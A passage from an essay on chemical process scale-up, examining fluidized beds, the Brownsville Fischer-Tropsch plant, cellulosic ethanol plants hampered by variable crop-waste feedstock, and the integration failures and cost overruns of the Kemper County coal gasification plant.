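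Constant power per volume does preserve the speed of mixing in the smallest eddies, so reactions fast enough that only this final stage of mixing matters may come through the enlargement fairly well. To keep the mixing time for the whole tank at 3.5 seconds, the large stirrer would have to turn at 500 turns a minute, which takes 100 times the power per cubic metre. For a common type of stirrer, that is about 800 kilowatts in a tank of 10 cubic metres. All of it would end up as heat, and it would heat the tank more than the reaction does.

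A competent designer should expect all of this, since it follows from a few lines of algebra. The small tank is a poor replica of the large one, but it's still good for measuring how fast the reaction goes and how much heat it releases. The designer can then put those figures into well-tested equations for the large tank. A plant is therefore unpredictable only if similarity fails and the designer also lacks equations that work at the larger size.

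### Fluidized beds

Engineers are much closer to that position with fluidized beds, reactors in which gas flows up through a powder fast enough to lift the particles, making the powder churn and flow like a boiling liquid. Knowlton and Karri (2026), in *Fluidization*, put heat transfer at about ten times that of a stationary bed and temperature differences within the bed at only 2 to 5 °C. Companies use fluidized beds to crack oil, make plastics and gasify coal, as at Kemper County in Mississippi.

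Most of the gas beyond the minimum needed to lift the powder rises as bubbles. Gas inside a bubble touches little catalyst, so it can leave the reactor without reacting. Bubbles merge as they rise, and larger bubbles exchange a smaller share of their gas with the powder because they have less surface for their volume and rise faster. A bubble 5 centimetres across rises at about 0.5 metres per second, and one 50 centimetres across rises at about 1.6.

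In a narrow laboratory tube, a bubble can grow until it fills the tube and pushes the powder above it upwards like a piston, which engineers call slugging. Wall friction also has a much larger effect, since a tube 5 centimetres wide has 80 square metres of wall per cubic metre and a vessel 5 metres wide has 0.8. Bakshi, Altantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Study of the effect of reactor scale on fluidization hydrodynamics*, conclude that the shape of a laboratory bed affects its flow so much that its results do not apply to large beds. In fine powders, bubbles split about as fast as they merge, so they stop growing at some size, and a bed comfortably wider than that is a better guide to a large one. For such powders, Chew and Cocco (2024), in *Fluidized Bed Scale-Up for Sustainability Challenges. 2. New Pathway*, recommend a diameter of at least 15 centimetres and preferably 20. Coarser,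 sandy powders need wider beds.

An engineer could try to make the small bed similar to the large one. At one tenth of the length, an equal Froude number requires 0.32 times the gas speed, and to keep the bubbling similar, the gas speed needed to lift the powder must fall by the same factor. For fine particles, this lifting speed rises roughly with the square of the diameter, so the particles must be about 0.56 times as wide. A 70-micrometre catalyst would become a 39-micrometre one, not far above the 30 micrometres below which particles tend to stick together. Changing the particle size to match the flow may also change the catalyst's activity, the products it favours and how it ages, which Maurer, Rüdisüli and colleagues call a dilemma in *Scale up of bubbling fluidized bed reactors with vertical internals*. Knowlton, Karri and Issangya argue that engineers generally cannot match dimensionless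 groups in pilot plants. They consider the method more useful for unheated models that help to improve an existing plant.

Some faults appear only above a certain size. In a deep bed of fine powder, the weight of the powder compresses the gas near the bottom, so part of the powder settles and the gas streams up one side instead of spreading out. This bypassing does not occur in a shallow laboratory bed at any gas speed. Knowlton and Karri report that every computer model entered in a 2011 test failed to predict it in a bed only 0.9 metres wide.

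Fluidized beds have been in commercial use for a century, but van Ommen and Chew (2026), in *Challenges and enablers in fluidization technology*, still describe scaling up the beds as "more an art than science".

### Baton Rouge and Brownsville

Even so, one of the fastest scale-ups in industrial history was of a fluidized bed. Catalytic cracking breaks the heavy molecules in oil into petrol and coats the catalyst with carbon, which has to be burned off. A fluidized catalyst can flow continuously from the reactor to a burner and back. In 1940 a group of oil and engineering companies formed to develop such a process. *100 Years of Scaling Up Fluidized Beds* (Chew, LaMarche and Cocco, 2023) reports that the group built the pilot plant in 1941 and that the full-size plant at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, ran in 1942. By 1945 there were 35 units in the United States.

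Three things helped engineers scale up the cracking units of the 1940s. The catalyst was a fine powder of the kind in which bubbles stop growing. The enlargement was also modest. According to Chew and colleagues, commercial units were 20 to 150 times the size of the pilots, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 times for simple tubular and stirred reactors. And the United States wanted aviation fuel for a war, so the plants did not have to beat a competitor on price.

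The plant at Brownsville, Texas, had none of that protection. It was designed to make petrol from natural gas by the Fischer-Tropsch reaction, which joins carbon monoxide and hydrogen into chains of hydrocarbons. Krishna and Sie (2000) calculate in *Design and scale-up of the Fischer–Tropsch bubble column slurry reactor* that the reaction releases enough heat to warm the gas by about 1,600 degrees if none is removed. The Hydrocol process ran the reaction in a fluidized bed of iron catalyst with bundles of cooling tubes inside. The tubes make up for the shortage of wall area, because a wider bed can hold more of them.

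The developers tested the process in a pilot plant at Olean, New York. In 1946 their company, Carthage Hydrocol, planned to spend about $14 million on a plant to make 5,900 barrels of petrol and 1,100 barrels of diesel and other oils a day, according to Gas Age's *Gasoline From Natural Gas* (1946). Later that year National Petroleum News' *Synthetic-Gas-Plant Construction Loan Authorized* (1946) put the cost at about $20 million, of which the US government would lend $9 million. The eventual loan was $18.5 million.

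The plant was built in 1950. It never exceeded 30 per cent of its planned output, and Carthage Hydrocol shut it in June 1953. *La synthèse d'essence échoue* (1957), a French translation of a report in the American trade magazine C&EN, describes what followed. Stanolind, an oil company with a chemical works next door, took the plant over in 1954 and rebuilt much of it. It installed new insulation and heat exchangers in the oxygen unit, repaired the generator for carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and built a second one. It also changed how it prepared the catalyst and fitted the reactors with internal cooling devices and a new type of catalyst filter. More changes proved necessary as the work went on. The engineers solved most of the technical problems, but the plant never ran continuously. In 1957 the owner closed it permanently, calling it a technical success but an economic failure.

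There is little evidence that the bubbles caused the plant's failure. Stanolind repaired units all over the plant, and the new cooling devices show only that heat removal in the reactors was one of the problems. *Fischer-Tropsch Refineries*, a history of such plants from the University of Pretoria, attributes the closure mainly to economics, and large new oil discoveries were being made in those years. It also records a design mistake unrelated to size. The designers left out the step that removes sulphur from the gas because the operators were supposed to replace poisoned catalyst while the reactor ran, but this hardly worked in practice. The size of the reactors is also uncertain. Krishna and Sie describe one 4 metres wide, while *Fischer-Tropsch Refineries* describes two, each 5 metres wide.

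Brownsville is good evidence that a process tested in a pilot plant can fall 70 per cent short of its planned output and remain unfixed after years of repairs, but it is weaker evidence for any particular cause. The idea was sound, since the South African company Sasol started up a bubbling, internally cooled reactor of the same general kind in 1989. By then Sasol had run another type of fluidized Fischer-Tropsch reactor for more than thirty years.

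### Partial similarity and intermediate sizes

When engineers cannot match every dimensionless number, they often match the most important one and calculate the effect of the rest, a method called partial similarity. The English engineer William Froude developed it for ships. He towed a model at the speed that gave it the same Froude number as the full-size ship, subtracted the calculated friction on its hull from the measured drag, scaled up the remainder, and added the friction calculated for the ship. This works because total drag is roughly the sum of wave drag and friction, and friction is easy to calculate separately.

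In chemistry an engineer can also do the reverse and slow the stirrer of the 10-litre tank to 108 turns a minute, so that it mixes as slowly as the 10-cubic-metre one. The engineer can then see in an afternoon whether the waste reaction gets worse. This is cheap, but it tests only for the fault that the engineer already suspects. Slowing the stirrer also makes other conditions wrong, such as the power per cubic metre, which falls to 1 per cent of its former value. For fluidized beds, Chew and Cocco estimate that a large unheated model costs more than $500,000 and takes 6 to 12 months, and they doubt that it often reproduces the flow in the hot reactor.

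Intermediate sizes cost far more. Chew and Cocco describe the usual sequence for a fluidized bed:

- a bench reactor 2.5 to 5 centimetres wide, usually not fluidized at all, for about $0.5 million
- a laboratory bed of 15 to 20 centimetres, for $1 million or more and 2 to 3 years
- a pilot unit of 30 to 45 centimetres, typically for more than $20 million
- often, a unit 0.5 to 1 metre wide and as deep as the commercial bed, which runs for 2 to 3 years

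Companies typically need about ten years to complete the whole scale-up path. Chew and colleagues estimate that leaving out one unit saves three years and $30 million, so the temptation to skip one is strong. Chew and Cocco propose designing the commercial plant at the outset and relying more on computer models. They calculate that this would bring start-up of a hypothetical acrylonitrile plant forward by 35 per cent.

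Test units of intermediate size give the designer several points on a curve instead of one, but they are not similar to the full plant either, so the designer still has to extrapolate. If the largest test vessel is 1 metre wide and the plant's is 5 metres wide, the plant's has 25 times the cross-section, and the tests will not reveal a fault that first appears between those sizes. RAND's finding that large plants performed no worse than small ones is consistent with this, because it concerned the size of the finished plant, not the jump from the last test unit.

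### Numbering up

Engineers can also avoid enlarging a unit by numbering up, which means building many copies of a small unit that already works. The German Fischer-Tropsch plants of the 1930s did this. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis* (2015) recounts that their engineers settled on a reactor that made 15 barrels a day and installed as many as each plant needed. At that size, Brownsville's planned 7,000 barrels a day would have taken about 470 reactors.

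Later designers put the small units inside one shell. A multi-tubular reactor holds many narrow tubes packed with catalyst and surrounded by boiling water. However many tubes there are, each has the large wall area, relative to its volume, of a laboratory reactor, so engineers can learn much about the whole reactor by testing a single full-length tube. Krishna and Sie report that the reactors Shell started up in Malaysia in 1993 each make about 3,000 barrels a day. They also note a weakness of the design: heat travels poorly through packed catalyst, so the middle of each tube runs hotter than the wall, and in an extreme case the temperature runs away. The gas must also divide evenly among the tubes.

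The main drawback of building many small units instead of one large one is the loss of economies of scale. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of process equipment rises with capacity to the power 0.6, so a unit with ten times the capacity costs about four times as much. Ten small units therefore cost about 2.5 times as much as the single large one. Making many identical units recovers part of the difference. The German engineers accepted the extra cost, but Sasol and Shell both chose larger reactors.

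Numbering up also helps only with the unit that engineers copy. With 470 small reactors, Carthage Hydrocol would still have needed oxygen for all of them. The oxygen plant it built was the largest in the world at the time, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Refineries*.

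## Feedstock variability: the cellulosic ethanol plants of the 2010s

Scale-up calculations for stirred tanks assume that the small and large tanks receive the same material. This assumption is unreliable for plants that turn crop waste into fuel, because their raw material changes with the weather, the soil and the farmer's machinery. Feedstock variability is the variation in a raw material's properties, such as moisture, mineral content and particle size, between and within deliveries. A pilot plant can run on a few clean, uniform batches, but a commercial plant has to process crop waste as it arrives from the field.

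This difference caused a lot of trouble for cellulosic ethanol, an alcohol fuel made from stalks, straw and other fibrous plant matter. Between 2013 and 2015, companies in the United States, Italy and Brazil opened six plants, each meant to make at least 10 million gallons (38 million litres) a year. Nguyen (2020), in *Engineering Assessment of Publicly Proposed Cellulosic Biofuel Plant Design*, concludes that most pioneer cellulosic plants worldwide never reached design capacity and many have shut. Nguyen is an engineer at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory and has experience operating such a plant.

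### From stalks to fuel

Ordinary ethanol plants ferment the starch in corn kernels or the sugar in cane juice. Stalks and leaves contain sugar too, but it is locked into long chains (cellulose and hemicellulose) that are bound together by lignin, the substance that makes wood stiff. A plant that uses corn stover, the stalks, leaves and cobs left after the grain harvest, gets the sugar out and ferments it in six steps:

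1. Harvest and baling: machines chop the stover, rake it into rows and press it into bales of about half a ton.
2. Size reduction: the plant removes the twine, breaks up the bales and mills the stover into small pieces.
3. Pretreatment: a screw forces the pieces into a pressurised reactor, where steam, often with dilute acid, loosens the fibres.
4. Enzymes: proteins from fungi cut the chains into single sugars at about 50 °C.
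5. Fermentation: yeast or bacteria turn the sugars into ethanol.
6. Distillation: heat separates the ethanol from the water and leftover solids.

Corn ethanol plants already fermented and distilled on a huge scale, so most of what was new was in the first four steps, where the material is a solid or a thick slurry. RAND had found more than thirty years earlier that plants processing solids performed far worse than others.

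### Six plants

The capacities and costs below come from *Cellulosic ethanol* (Lynd, Liang and colleagues, 2017). DuPont's cost includes its system for collecting stover. Bagasse is the pulp left after a mill squeezes the juice from sugarcane.

| Plant | Feedstock | Design capacity (million gallons a year) | Cost ($ million) | Cost per gallon of yearly capacity | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abengoa, Hugoton, Kansas | Corn stover, straw | 25 | 445 | $17.78 | Stopped in 2015, later sold |
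| DuPont, Nevada, Iowa | Corn stover | 30 | 500 | $16.67 | Stopped in 2017, later sold |
| POET-DSM, Emmetsburg, Iowa | Corn stover | 20 | 275 | $13.75 | Mothballed in 2019 |
| Beta Renewables, Crescentino, Italy | Grass | 13.4 | 171 | $12.76 | Stopped in 2017, later sold |
| GranBio, Alagoas, Brazil | Bagasse, straw | 21.6 | 265 | $12.27 | Not in commercial production in 2022 |
| Raízen, Piracicaba, Brazil | Bagasse, straw | 10.6 | 102 | $9.62 | Meeting its production targets in 2022 |

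The owners published few production figures, so it is hard to tell how far each plant fell short. Nguyen reports that the pioneer plants missed their targets for both throughput and ethanol yield per ton of feed. According to Physics Today's *Whatever happened to cellulosic ethanol?* (2022), the US Congress had required 16 billion gallons of cellulosic ethanol by 2022, which would have taken 640 plants the size of Hugoton. By that year, none of the three American plants was making cellulosic ethanol.

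### Bales, soil and twine

A plant of Hugoton's size needs about 950 tons of dry stover a day, if each ton yields the 75 gallons that Lynd and colleagues consider reasonable. That is about 1,900 large square bales, or one every 45 seconds. Nguyen cites tests on a research reactor that handled 200 kilograms a day. A single bale would have supplied that reactor for more than two days, and its operators could have picked through the bale by hand.

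Farmers in the Corn Belt collect stover between mid-September and the end of November, when it often rains. In a Wisconsin trial that Nguyen cites, stover dried to about 20 per cent moisture, the level suitable for baling, within four days of the grain harvest in only one attempt out of four. Wet stover is hard to move and mill. One 20-inch screw conveyor moved 11.2 tons of dry matter an hour at 6 per cent moisture but 2.2 tons at 30 per cent, with frequent surges in the motor current. A hammer mill's capacity fell from 15 tons an hour at 7 per cent moisture to less than 8 at 20 per cent. A plant sized for dry bales could therefore lose half or more of its intake during a wet week.

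Raking the stover into rows also picks up soil. Ash, the mineral matter left after burning, can make up as much as 12 per cent of the stover. At 950 tons of stover a day, that is up to 114 tons of minerals, and the grit quickly wears down the screw that feeds the pretreatment reactor.

Six plastic twines hold each square bale together. The machines that remove them succeed about 95 per cent of the time, so a plant of Hugoton's size would have some 95 bales a day with twine still attached. Any twine that workers miss can plug pipes and equipment further on. Hammer mills produce fines, very small particles that collect wherever one conveyor drops its load onto another. Fines also block the drain holes in the reactor's screw feeder, which then floods and stops.

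Uneven feed also causes trouble beyond the reactor. Undercooked fibres resist the enzymes, and in several plants they packed into solid boards inside the heat exchangers that cool the slurry before fermentation. In dilute-acid pretreatment, overcooking creates substances that inhibit the yeast.

These faults were worse because the steps were closely coupled. The pioneer plants typically stored less than 12 hours' worth of milled stover between the mill and the reactor, so the reactor ran out of feed if the mill stopped for longer than that. If the reactor stopped, the storage bin filled up and the mill had to stop too. Nguyen recommends milling the stover at separate depots, so that trouble in one business does not shut down the other.

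### Which faults a designer could have foreseen

Nguyen's assessment is mostly expert judgement, written after the American plants had closed, and the depots it recommends are close to the laboratory's own research. It gives no output figures for individual plants. But the conveyor and mill measurements do not depend on hindsight, because a developer could have made them with a conveyor and some damp stover before building a plant.

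Other industries already knew how to avoid some of these problems. Livestock farmers have long stored chopped, damp crops in compacted piles, a method called ensiling. It keeps moisture steadier than baling does, loses about 5 per cent of the dry matter instead of 12, and almost never leads to a fire. All three American plants had fires in their bale stacks. Their designers had adopted farmers' existing baling methods and bought equipment made for wood chips. Stover is lighter and stringier than wood, and Nguyen says that such plants inevitably struggled. A designer who knew everything that farmers, feed producers and paper makers knew could probably have avoided a good share of the trouble. This is evidence against the claim that nobody could work out in advance how such material would behave.

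Some of the faults were harder to foresee. Bales stored outdoors for months take up water and soil and begin to rot, and Nguyen says these changes are neither consistent nor predictable. The valves and pipes that carried material out of the pretreatment reactor also eroded severely, probably because the material moved much faster than the designers had allowed for. Nguyen wants plants to use sensors to measure the incoming material and machine-learning controls to adjust to it, but in 2020 the sensors still needed research.

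Stover is harvested once a year, which limits how fast anyone can learn about the harvest. A firm that changes how farmers cut and bale stover has to wait until the next autumn to test the change at full scale. Weather also varies from year to year, so one good harvest would not prove that the method works in a wet year.

### Oil prices, fuel rules and company finances

People in the industry also blame the market. Lynd and colleagues report that corn ethanol sold for an average of $2.68 a gallon in months when oil cost about $100 a barrel, and for $1.57 in months when it cost about $30, as in March 2016. The six plants cost an average of $13.81 per gallon of yearly capacity, compared with about $2 for a corn ethanol plant. Recovering a fifth of the capital each year would add $2.76 to the cost of each gallon, more than the selling price even with oil at $100. Stover at $60 to $80 a tonne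 adds another $0.73 to $0.97 a gallon.

Enzymes also cost $1.82 per gallon of ethanol, at a dose of 10 kilograms per tonne of feed, a price of $15 a kilogram and a yield of 82.5 gallons per tonne. These plants made their own enzymes, so part of that cost is already in the capital figure. All these figures are for a plant running at full capacity. At half capacity, the capital charge alone doubles to $5.52 a gallon.

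The plants therefore depended on government support. US law required refiners to blend in set amounts of cellulosic fuel, which made it worth more than the market price. But the rules were unstable. Brian Davison of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Physics Today that regulators once announced the final value for a year 18 months after that year had begun. POET-DSM blamed this instability when it mothballed its plant.

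Company finances explain the timing of some closures. Abengoa, a Spanish engineering group, sought creditor protection in November 2015, and the Italian owner of Beta Renewables did the same in 2017. Those closures are weak evidence about whether engineers could have fixed the plants. DuPont had plenty of money but left the business two years after opening its plant, soon after merging with Dow Chemical.

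None of this can explain why a wet load of stover moves through a conveyor at a fifth of the normal rate. An owner might run a loss-making plant slowly on purpose, but that would not clog its heat exchangers. Raízen's plant at Piracicaba, in Brazil, faced the same fall in oil prices and also depended on the American rules, since it exported all its cellulosic ethanol to the United States and Europe, yet it kept running. Most likely, feedstock trouble kept the American plants' output low, and cheap oil and uncertain support then removed the owners' reason to pay for further repairs.

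POET-DSM's plant lasted about five years, the longest of the three. POET cut its stover high and didn't rake it, which kept soil out of the bales. That fits the physical explanation, but POET was already a large ethanol producer and may have been more patient.

### Why Piracicaba recovered

Sugar mills crush the whole cane stalk for its juice, so the bagasse is already at the mill, in pieces and without twine. Lee Lynd, who co-founded a cellulosic ethanol company that failed, told Physics Today that this cheap, established supply more than makes up for bagasse being harder to convert than corn stover. If so, the plant with the harder-to-convert feedstock did better because that feedstock was easier to obtain and handle. Building next to an existing mill also saves money, and Piracicaba was the cheapest of the six plants per gallon of capacity.

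But using bagasse did not guarantee commercial production. GranBio's plant, also in Brazil, used the same materials, yet in 2022 Physics Today described the Piracicaba plant as the world's only commercial producer of cellulosic ethanol.

Raízen, a joint venture between the oil company Shell and the Brazilian group Cosan, also spent years correcting its plant. The plant began commercial production in 2014. In 2022 a Raízen director said it had overcome some challenges and met its production targets for the previous three years. By the company's account, then, the recovery took about five years, in line with the four or five that Hess found typical of innovative process plants. The production targets may be lower than the plant's design capacity, however.

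### Raízen's expansion and retreat

In 2022 Raízen planned to have 20 cellulosic plants by 2030. It planned to spend R$6 billion on five of them, according to TTR Data's *Raízen to invest BRL 6bn to build five new cellulosic ethanol plants*. Lynd thought that a success would be much easier to repeat in Brazil, where about a hundred other mills had suitable feed, than in the United States, where each new plant would need its own supply network.

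The new plants did produce fuel. Williams' bulletin *RAÍZEN* puts Raízen's cellulosic ethanol sales in the second quarter of the 2025–26 harvest at 42,900 cubic metres, or 11.3 million gallons. That is more than the Piracicaba plant was designed to make in a year, although some of it may have come from stocks.

By then Raízen was in serious financial trouble. *Aumento da percepção de risco* (Lobo, February 2026), a credit note from the bank Santander, attributed the company's heavy debt to intense investment, high interest rates and weak harvests. Raízen began an out-of-court reorganization in March, according to its *2025-26 Integrated Report* (2026). In July a court approved the plan, which covered about R$61.4 billion of debt, according to Petronotícias' *JUSTIÇA DE SÃO PAULO CONCEDE À RAIZEN A HOMOLOGAÇÃO DE SEU PLANO*. The R$6 billion planned for five cellulosic plants equals about a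 tenth of that debt, so the technology can have caused only a small part of the company's difficulties.

On 3 December 2026 The Rio Times' *Raízen Cuts Cane-Waste Ethanol to One Plant* (2026) reported that the company would make cellulosic ethanol only at Valparaíso, in the state of São Paulo. The plan excludes the pioneer plant at Piracicaba, which took five years to correct. Raízen cited its restructuring and current market conditions, according to InfoMoney's *Raízen passará a concentrar produção de E2G na unidade Univalem* (2026). The money spent on building the other plants is gone whether they run or not. An owner therefore has reason to stop a finished plant only if its fuel sells for less than it costs to make or if the plant needs more money than the owner can spare, and either could be true of a plant that works as designed.

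## Integration: the Kemper County coal gasification plant

The stover plants stopped whenever one of their closely coupled steps stopped for long. The Kemper County plant in Mississippi, which turned coal into gas and burned the gas to make electricity, had many more such dependencies between steps. In some cases, an early step could not run properly until a later one was already working.

Integration risk is the chance that process steps that each work alone will fail together, because each depends on the output, heat or timing of the others. It is separate from ordinary unreliability, which a designer can calculate from each step's own record. If a plant needs ten steps in a row, and each is out of service at random 5 per cent of the time, all ten run together only about 60 per cent of the time. Integration risk covers failures that the separate records leave out, such as a step that fails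 only because somebody changed the one before it. RAND found that new links between proven steps did not help explain plants' output, so Kemper needs careful examination before it counts as evidence that such links matter.

### What the plant was meant to do

Mississippi Power, a subsidiary of the utility Southern Company, built the plant beside a mine for lignite, a soft brown coal. Kemper's lignite is about 45 per cent water and 12 per cent ash, according to Lunsford's Southern Company presentation, *Kemper County IGCC* (2017). The plant was to generate up to 582 megawatts and capture 65 per cent of the carbon. Mississippi Power planned to sell the carbon dioxide to an oil company, which would pump it into old fields to force out more oil.

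Dryers and mills turned the lignite into powder, and feeders pushed the powder into two gasifiers at about 43 times atmospheric pressure. A gasifier heats coal with too little air to burn it fully, which produces syngas, a fuel gas containing carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Coolers used heat from the syngas to make steam, and filters caught the ash. Water washed out ammonia, a catalyst converted most of the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and a solvent removed sulphur and carbon dioxide. Each gasifier supplied one gas turbine, and a shared steam turbine used the leftover heat.

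*Kemper County IGCC Project Update*, written for Power Magazine by managers from Southern and the engineering firm KBR, describes how tightly these steps were tied together to save energy. The gas turbines' own compressors supplied about 40 per cent of the gasifiers' air, so each gasifier drew air from the turbine that burned its gas. Heat from later steps dried the lignite. About 12 per cent of the cleaned syngas was recycled, partly to keep the ash in the gasifier moving. Kemper's operators had to adjust the coal, the air and the turbine together, whereas operators of an ordinary gas-fired plant can open a valve when they need more fuel.

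### The test unit at Wilsonville

Southern, KBR and the US Department of Energy (DOE) had been developing the gasifier since 1996 at a test site in Wilsonville, Alabama. *Update on Gasification Testing at the Power Systems Development Facility* (Dorminey, Leonard and colleagues, 2008) gives the test unit's capacity as about 50 million British thermal units an hour, or 15 megawatts of heat. DOE's *The Proposed Action and Alternatives*, a chapter of the draft environmental review, gives the design feed of each Kemper gasifier as 290 tons of lignite an hour. At the average heat content of Kemper's lignite, that is about 900 megawatts of heat, or 60 times the test unit's capacity.

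A scale-up factor of 60 is not reckless for this type of equipment, because the gasifier descends from the fluidized catalytic cracker, which engineers enlarged by similar factors in the 1940s. The Wilsonville unit had also run for more than 15,600 hours, 2,300 of them on Mississippi lignite, though from a different mine. But its maximum pressure was only about half of Kemper's, so the two gasifiers were not similar in the engineering sense. Engineers at Wilsonville also tested advanced gas cleaning only on a side stream, in small reactors and scrubbers.

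Kemper also had the world's largest fluidized-bed coal dryers, solvent units and carbon dioxide compressors, and a high-pressure dust filter three times larger than any before it, according to the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Kemper County Energy Facility* (2017). RAND counts large scale-ups as new technology, so by its rule Kemper had at least five new steps. It also had a solid feed, and in RAND's sample that combination was associated with very low output.

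### Cost, schedule and hours of operation

Regulators certified the plant at a cost of $2.4 billion, after subtracting $245 million in federal grants and excluding the mine and the carbon dioxide pipeline, according to Power Magazine's *Kemper, Now Slated to Start in Late June*. The state let Mississippi Power charge customers for no more than $2.88 billion. ENR's *Cost Pressures, Delay Worries Sour Two Southern Co. Projects* reported an early warning from the state's consultant, who expected the plant to cost $3 billion to $3.15 billion.

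URS, the engineering firm that monitored the project for the regulators, gave a final forecast of $5.946 billion for costs subject to the cap and another $1.570 billion for costs outside it (*IM Monthly Report*, 2017). The ratio of estimated to final cost was about 0.40 for the capped costs. RAND's average ratio for estimates made before a project was fully defined was 0.62, but RAND corrected for inflation and outside events, and the Kemper ratio is not corrected for either.

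Mississippi Power broke ground in June 2010 and planned to start commercial operation in May 2014. The turbines began running on natural gas in August 2014. Operators first fed coal to a gasifier in July 2016 and first sent syngas to a turbine that October. Southern suspended the coal side of the plant on 28 June 2017.

By then one gasifier had made syngas for 2,236 hours and the other for 3,077. The 224 days of gasification that Southern and the Energy Department both cite must be the total for the two gasifiers. Both gasifiers and both turbines ran together on syngas for a total of 138 hours, never for more than 54 hours at a stretch. The turbines generated 164,900 megawatt-hours from syngas, about 15 days' output at full load.

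### What went wrong in start-up

The table lists the main faults that Lunsford and the URS monitors recorded. The last column is a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Fault | Immediate cause | Could the designers have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Dryers and mills struggled with the lignite | Moisture and particle size often fell outside the design range | Largely, since wet lignite had already caused feed trouble at Wilsonville |
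| The gasifier's heat-resistant lining flaked and blocked ash removal | A workshop had installed it badly | The flaking began before start-up |
| Tubes in the syngas coolers leaked | The tubes were too thin where welds joined them to their supports | Yes, by the stress calculation that engineers ran afterwards |
| Too much contaminated water reached the treatment unit | The gas scrubbers had damaged parts and poorly designed trays | Partly |
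| Salt clogged the ammonia equipment | The water was too alkaline for its dissolved gases to separate properly | The chemistry was familiar, but the water's make-up was hard to predict |
| The nitrogen plant could not start both gasifiers at once | It was too small | Yes, from the flow balance |
| Coarse ash did not leave the gasifier reliably | Changes to the coal feed produced larger particles than the ash system could easily handle | Only once somebody had proposed the change |

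The coarse-ash fault is the clearest case of integration risk. Dorminey and colleagues report that the two new ash-removal systems ran for more than 8,000 hours without a breakdown in tests at Wilsonville. At Kemper, engineers altered the coal feed to fix a different problem, and the larger particles disrupted the coarse-ash system.

A fault in one unit could also delay the start-up of another. According to URS's *IM Monthly Report* (2016), a pin fell out of a valve in the coal-feed system on 13 October 2016. The valve stayed open, and gas at about 950 °C flowed backwards into the feeder, so the operators shut the gasifier down. The sulphuric acid unit, at the far end of the plant, needed gas from a running gasifier to prepare its catalyst. The shutdown stopped that work and delayed the unit's first run.

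Some problems also arose only because the plant had two gasifiers. Scrubber water overwhelmed the treatment unit only when both ran at high coal rates. Because the nitrogen plant was too small, operators had to get one gasifier running and use its recycled syngas before they could start the other.

Other faults were unrelated to integration. URS blamed many leaks mainly on poor installation and quality control, including missing or inadequate welds. Workers had also left metal plates in some hoppers, which sent coal dust into the scrubbers and plugged them.

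### New physics at full scale

Gasifier B gives the best evidence of a physical surprise. In August 2016, within weeks of the first coal, its bed stopped circulating properly and hot spots appeared on its shell. URS worried about how long the lining would last, the vibration of the gasifiers and the risk that overheated ash would fuse into lumps. Eleven months of interrupted running were not enough to answer these questions. Lunsford concedes that even the repaired coolers had not run long enough to prove reliable.

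Even so, the gasifier seems to have scaled up better than the equipment around it. Southern and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which had both helped to develop it and had an interest in calling it a success, say it reached 100 per cent of its design coal feed. URS, which had no such interest, put one gasifier's rate on the last night of operation at just above 80 per cent of design, the highest to that date. The figures may refer to different gasifiers or measures. Either way, the gasifier, which had already been tested for thousands of hours, came close to its design rate.

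### Construction ahead of design

Mississippi Power bought most of the large equipment in the summer and autumn of 2010 and began building at the same time. Yet Southern Company's *Kemper County IGCC Final Public Design Report* (2018), which describes the plant at the end of detailed design, has technical sections dating from October 2013, seven months before the planned opening. Overlapping design, purchasing and construction saves time if the design stays fixed, but if it changes, the contractor has to alter pipes and steel already in place, and units bought early may no longer match the equipment around them.

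The monitors did not trace any particular fault to this overlap in their reports, so it is uncertain how much it contributed to the plant's problems. There is better evidence of how haste affected the lining. Engineers saw it flaking while it dried, but the construction schedule left no time to replace it, so they started up with a lining they knew was defective.

### Alleged concealment

In 2012 Mississippi Power said the plant was more than 70 per cent complete, on schedule and within budget. Schlissel (2012), in *The Kemper IGCC Project*, disputed this using the company's own monthly reports and the URS figures. He estimated that the plant was 40 to 45 per cent complete, according to eNewsPF's *At Less Than 50% Complete, Plant is Delayed and Over Budget*. In 2016 a New York Times investigation, based partly on secret recordings by Brett Wingo, an engineer at the plant, found that Southern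 had "drastically understated the project's cost and timetable", as quoted by Fehrenbacher (2016) in *This Clean Coal Plant Is the Latest Green Disaster for Mississippi*. According to a copy of the Times article on the website Clear The Air, Southern's chief executive, Tom Fanning, blamed "unknown unknowns", but many of the problems had been broadly known for years.

PBS's *Struggles for power plant with White House backing raise concerns* reports Southern's reply that two investigations had found Wingo's concerns unsubstantiated. A group of pipeline companies sued, alleging that Southern had hidden the true start date while they spent about $100 million on a pipeline for Kemper's carbon dioxide. Shareholders also sued. In November 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission closed its investigation without recommending action. That is some evidence against fraud, but it does not show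 that the forecasts were honest.

Concealment could explain why the project went on for so long and why each new delay surprised outsiders, but it cannot explain why an ammonia unit clogged.

### Cheap natural gas

Lunsford gives fuel prices as the main reason for the shutdown. Forecasts of natural gas prices had fallen by 60 to 70 per cent since regulators approved the plant in 2010. The turbines could already run on natural gas, so the gasifiers were worth finishing only if using lignite saved enough on fuel to cover the gasifiers' running costs and repairs. Southern found in its analysis that it would do so only if gas prices were high. Replacing the leaking coolers' superheaters would have taken another 18 to 24 months and cost about $164 million.

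The regulators then pressed for a settlement under which the plant would burn only natural gas. In November 2017, workers were still trying to clear hardened ash from the walls of one gasifier, and some 850,000 tons of lignite lay in the open. By the time the Mississippi Public Service Commission (2018) approved a settlement, Mississippi Power had written off more than $6.4 billion, which it agreed never to recover from customers. The power station has kept running on gas.

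### Edwardsport

Duke Energy's 618-megawatt plant at Edwardsport, Indiana, is about the same size as Kemper and also gasifies coal to run two gas turbines. Duke estimated the cost at about $2 billion in 2007 and spent about $3.5 billion, an estimate ratio of 0.57. The plant began commercial operation in June 2013. Its gasifiers performed poorly at first, but Duke repaired them and kept gasifying coal for years.

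Duke used less new technology at Edwardsport. It bought General Electric gasifiers of a type that had run at a Florida power station since 1996, fed them harder, drier coal than Kemper's and left out carbon capture. Cheap gas hurt Edwardsport too, so gas prices alone do not explain why Kemper's owner gave up. When gas price forecasts fell again in 2017, Kemper still needed expensive repairs, while Edwardsport had been operating for four years. Two plants are too few to separate the effect of new technology from that of management, but the comparison fits RAND's results on new steps.

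### How much was physical surprise

Most of the overspending came before operators first fed coal into the gasifiers in July 2016. Early that month, Fehrenbacher put the expected cost at more than $6.6 billion. The final forecast was about $7.5 billion, so faults found while running on coal can account for less than $1 billion of an overrun of several billion. The rest points to a poor first estimate, slow construction and changes to an unfinished design.

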